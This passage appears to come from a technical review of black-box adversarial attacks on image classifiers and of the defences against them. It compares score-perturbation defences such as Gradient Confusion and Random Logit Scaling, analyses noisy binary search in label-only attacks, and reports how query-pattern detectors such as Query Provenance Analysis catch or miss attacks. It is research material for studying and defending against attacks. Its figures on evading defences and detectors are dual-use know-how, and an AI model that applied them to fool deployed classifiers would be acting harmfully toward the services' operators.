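Averaging removes random errors, so Javeri and colleagues (October 2026) use a consistent error instead. Their Gradient Confusion Defense always returns the same altered probabilities for the same picture. It computes the slope of every logit with respect to every pixel value, then searches for probabilities that would make the attacker infer a gradient pointing as far as possible from the true one. It keeps the top label and aims to limit the total change in the probabilities to 0.5. The defence adds about 15% to the model's response time.

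The table gives their results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and 1,000 queries. AAA, a defence from 2022, reshapes the scores so that the attacker's loss rises and falls like a sine wave.

| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | Square Attack success | SignHunter success | Bandit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Random Noise Defense, ν = 0.01 | 1.0 | 80.5% | 66.5% | 41.5% |
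| Gaussian noise on the logits | 0.6 | 64.1% | 38.8% | 47.7% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 47.3% | 21.1% | 25.1% |
| AAA | 0.1 | 43.4% | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Gradient Confusion | 0 | 30.7% | 14.5% | 28.1% |

Gradient Confusion was the strongest defence in two of these three tests. On a vision transformer, however, it did worse than AAA against Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of pictures against Gradient Confusion and 26.7% against AAA. Gradient Confusion also distorts the scores more than Random Logit Scaling does. On ImageNet, its total change in the probabilities averaged 0.58, above the intended limit, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling.

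The theory explains only part of the effect. Javeri and colleagues prove that, for small steps, a search attack has at least about a θ/180 chance of misjudging a change, where θ is the angle in degrees between the true gradient and the altered gradient the attacker sees. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the average angle stayed around 25 to 28 degrees, which implies errors in about 15% of comparisons. An attacker who followed the altered gradient would still gain about 89% as much per step as one who followed the true gradient. Their other theorem, on attacks that estimate gradients, predicts a slowdown when the angle exceeds 90 degrees. The measured angles seem too small to account for the fall in success from 99.4% to 30.7%, so abrupt changes in the altered scores may also contribute.

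Two adaptive versions of Square Attack were tried on the vision transformer. One averages ten answers, and the other, called Pendulum, reverses direction when it stops making progress. *Random Logit Scaling* introduced Pendulum to attack AAA, and it raised Square Attack's success rate against that defence on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%. The better of the two versions succeeded on 30.1% of pictures against Gradient Confusion, 36.2% against Random Logit Scaling and 40.5% against AAA.

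The 30.1% is lower than the 33.8% the ordinary Square Attack achieved on the same network. Averaging wastes queries when every repetition returns the same answer, so neither adaptation helped. If the ordinary attack is also counted, the lead over Random Logit Scaling shrinks to 2.4 points, which could be chance with 1,000 pictures. The two papers also share an author, so the comparison is not independent.

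Both defences leave the predicted label unchanged, so they do nothing against an attacker who uses only the label. *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges this but argues that decision-based attacks need many more queries, thousands rather than the dozens that score-based attacks need. That difference has since shrunk. Random Logit Scaling held Square Attack to a 48.5% success rate. Under the same l-infinity limit and query budget, the label-only attack ADBA fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on almost every picture, with a median of a few hundred queries. Unless the model also resists label-only attacks, disturbing its scores may do little more than change which attack works best.

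### Random answers in a binary search

Noise on the picture can change the label, so it also affects binary search. Suppose that each answer is wrong with a fixed probability of 5%. The 26-query search that HopSkipJumpAttack uses on an ImageNet picture is free of error with a probability of

0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.26

Ordinary binary search cannot correct a wrong answer, because it never returns to the half of the line it discarded. If the first answer is wrong and the rest are right, the search ends at the middle of the line, however far away the boundary is. But a wrong answer at the twentieth query moves the result by less than a millionth of the line's length.

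The attacker can reduce these errors by repeating each query and taking the majority answer. Sending each query three times raises the chance of an error-free search to 83% and uses 78 queries, while sending it five times raises the chance to 97% and uses 130. Another method uses fewer queries by keeping a probability for every possible position of the crossing and updating all of them after each answer, so later answers can outweigh an early mistake. An answer with a 5% error rate carries about 0.71 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a reliable answer, so reliably achieving the precision of 26 halvings takes at least about 37 queries.

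In practice, the error rate falls with distance from the boundary. If the defender adds noise of size ν to the picture and the boundary is flat, the chance of a wrong label is 50% at the boundary, 16% at a distance of ν and 0.13% at 3ν. Mistakes are therefore rare early in the search, where they would do the most damage, and common near the end. With ν = 0.02 and a line of length 40 that crosses the boundary at a right angle, the bracket is 0.039 long after ten halvings, about twice ν. The remaining 16 answers become less and less reliable, and the last few are nearly random. The search still finds the boundary to within a few times ν, which may be close enough for an attacker who doesn't need a minimal perturbation.

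With noise, greater precision takes many more queries. Near the boundary, an attacker can use n answers to locate the crossing with a typical error of about 1.25ν/√n, so reducing the error to a tenth of ν takes about 157 queries, and reducing it to a hundredth takes about 15,700. Without noise, each tenfold gain in precision takes only three or four more queries.

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) designed *PopSkipJump*, a version of HopSkipJumpAttack for models whose answers vary randomly. It replaces ordinary binary search with the kind of probabilistic search described above. It treats the chance of a wrong label as a smooth curve along the line and chooses the queries expected to give the most information about where the curve crosses 50%. It stops when the estimate is good enough. It also adjusts the number of noisy copies used to estimate the gradient. The attack uses more queries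 as the noise grows, and about as many as HopSkipJumpAttack when there is no noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that randomized defences gave almost no extra robustness against it.

The noise that the attacker adds to estimate the gradient has to grow as well. For a flat boundary, the defender's noise multiplies the value of each label by

σ² / (σ² + ν²)

If the attacker's noise and the defence's noise are the same size, each label is half as useful, so the attacker needs twice as many. The original HopSkipJumpAttack uses noise far smaller than one brightness level, so its labels would be almost useless against a ν of 0.02. An attack designed for consistent answers can therefore fail completely on a model that an attack with larger noise can fool, as long as the boundary is flat enough for the larger noise to be useful.

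### Looking for clusters of similar queries

A defender can also monitor the queries without changing the answers. Ordinary users mostly send unrelated pictures, while an attacker sends hundreds or thousands of variations on one. The noisy copies used to estimate a gradient lie close together, and so do the last queries of a binary search.

Earlier detectors such as BlackLight and PIHA compare each new picture with the stored ones and reject it if it is too similar to any of them. *Query Provenance Analysis* examines the pattern of the whole sequence of queries. It builds a graph by linking each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack that estimates gradients queries a cluster of pictures around the current one, takes a step, then queries another cluster. Its graph grows into an orderly tree, while ordinary queries form scattered groups. A quick statistical test filters out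 most of the harmless queries, and a graph neural network examines the rest.

Some later attacks largely evaded the earlier detectors, succeeding 77.63% of the time against BlackLight and 87.72% against PIHA in tests on four image datasets. *Query Provenance Analysis* reduced this to 4.08% and processed up to 7.67 times as many queries in the same time as the earlier detectors. Its own developers reported these results, and the earlier detectors also looked strong until researchers designed attacks against them.

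The reported false-positive rate is 0.04%. On a service with a million ordinary queries a day, that would mean about 400 false alarms, so the penalty for a flagged query can't be too severe. The defender also has to store and search past queries from all users, because the paper assumes that attackers can easily switch between accounts. The system clears this store from time to time to keep it from growing indefinitely.

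Detection works best against the attacks that need the most queries. A transfer attack may send a single picture, which leaves no cluster to find, and DPAttack can succeed within ten queries, which gives a detector few queries to examine.

### Whether a larger bill is a defence

Critics of randomized defences object that they make an attack need more queries without making the model more robust, because the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker may find them another way. Khan and colleagues found that a white-box attacker could overcome their output noise by averaging a few answers, and they acknowledge that the noise does nothing against transfer attacks. *Random Logit Scaling* likewise offers no guarantee of robustness and acknowledges that enough repeated queries could cancel its effect.

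Defenders reply that needing more queries makes an attack harder for someone who can only query the model. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's vision service once allowed, 10,000 queries take under six minutes. With 201 times as many queries, as in the first example, the attack takes more than 18 hours. *Random Logit Scaling* adds that repeated queries make an attack easier to detect, and a service that penalizes flagged pictures makes the attack harder still.

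This reply is reasonable where queries are expensive or closely watched and the attacker has no good surrogate. It fails if the attacker can run the model without limit, or if a label-only attack gets round the defence with an ordinary number of queries. The increase in queries also depends on how well the attacker adapts. The factor of 801 for Random Noise Defense falls to 9 if the attacker raises σ from 0.001 to 0.01. A published query count therefore means little unless the testers also tuned the attacker's step size.

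A defender can combine noise with a model that is already harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that Square Attack failed on 11.6% of pictures with random noise alone, on 49.9% with a network trained on adversarial examples, and on 73.0% with both. The attacker tuned the attack in each case. Ordinary accuracy was 87.4% with both defences and 96.6% with neither.
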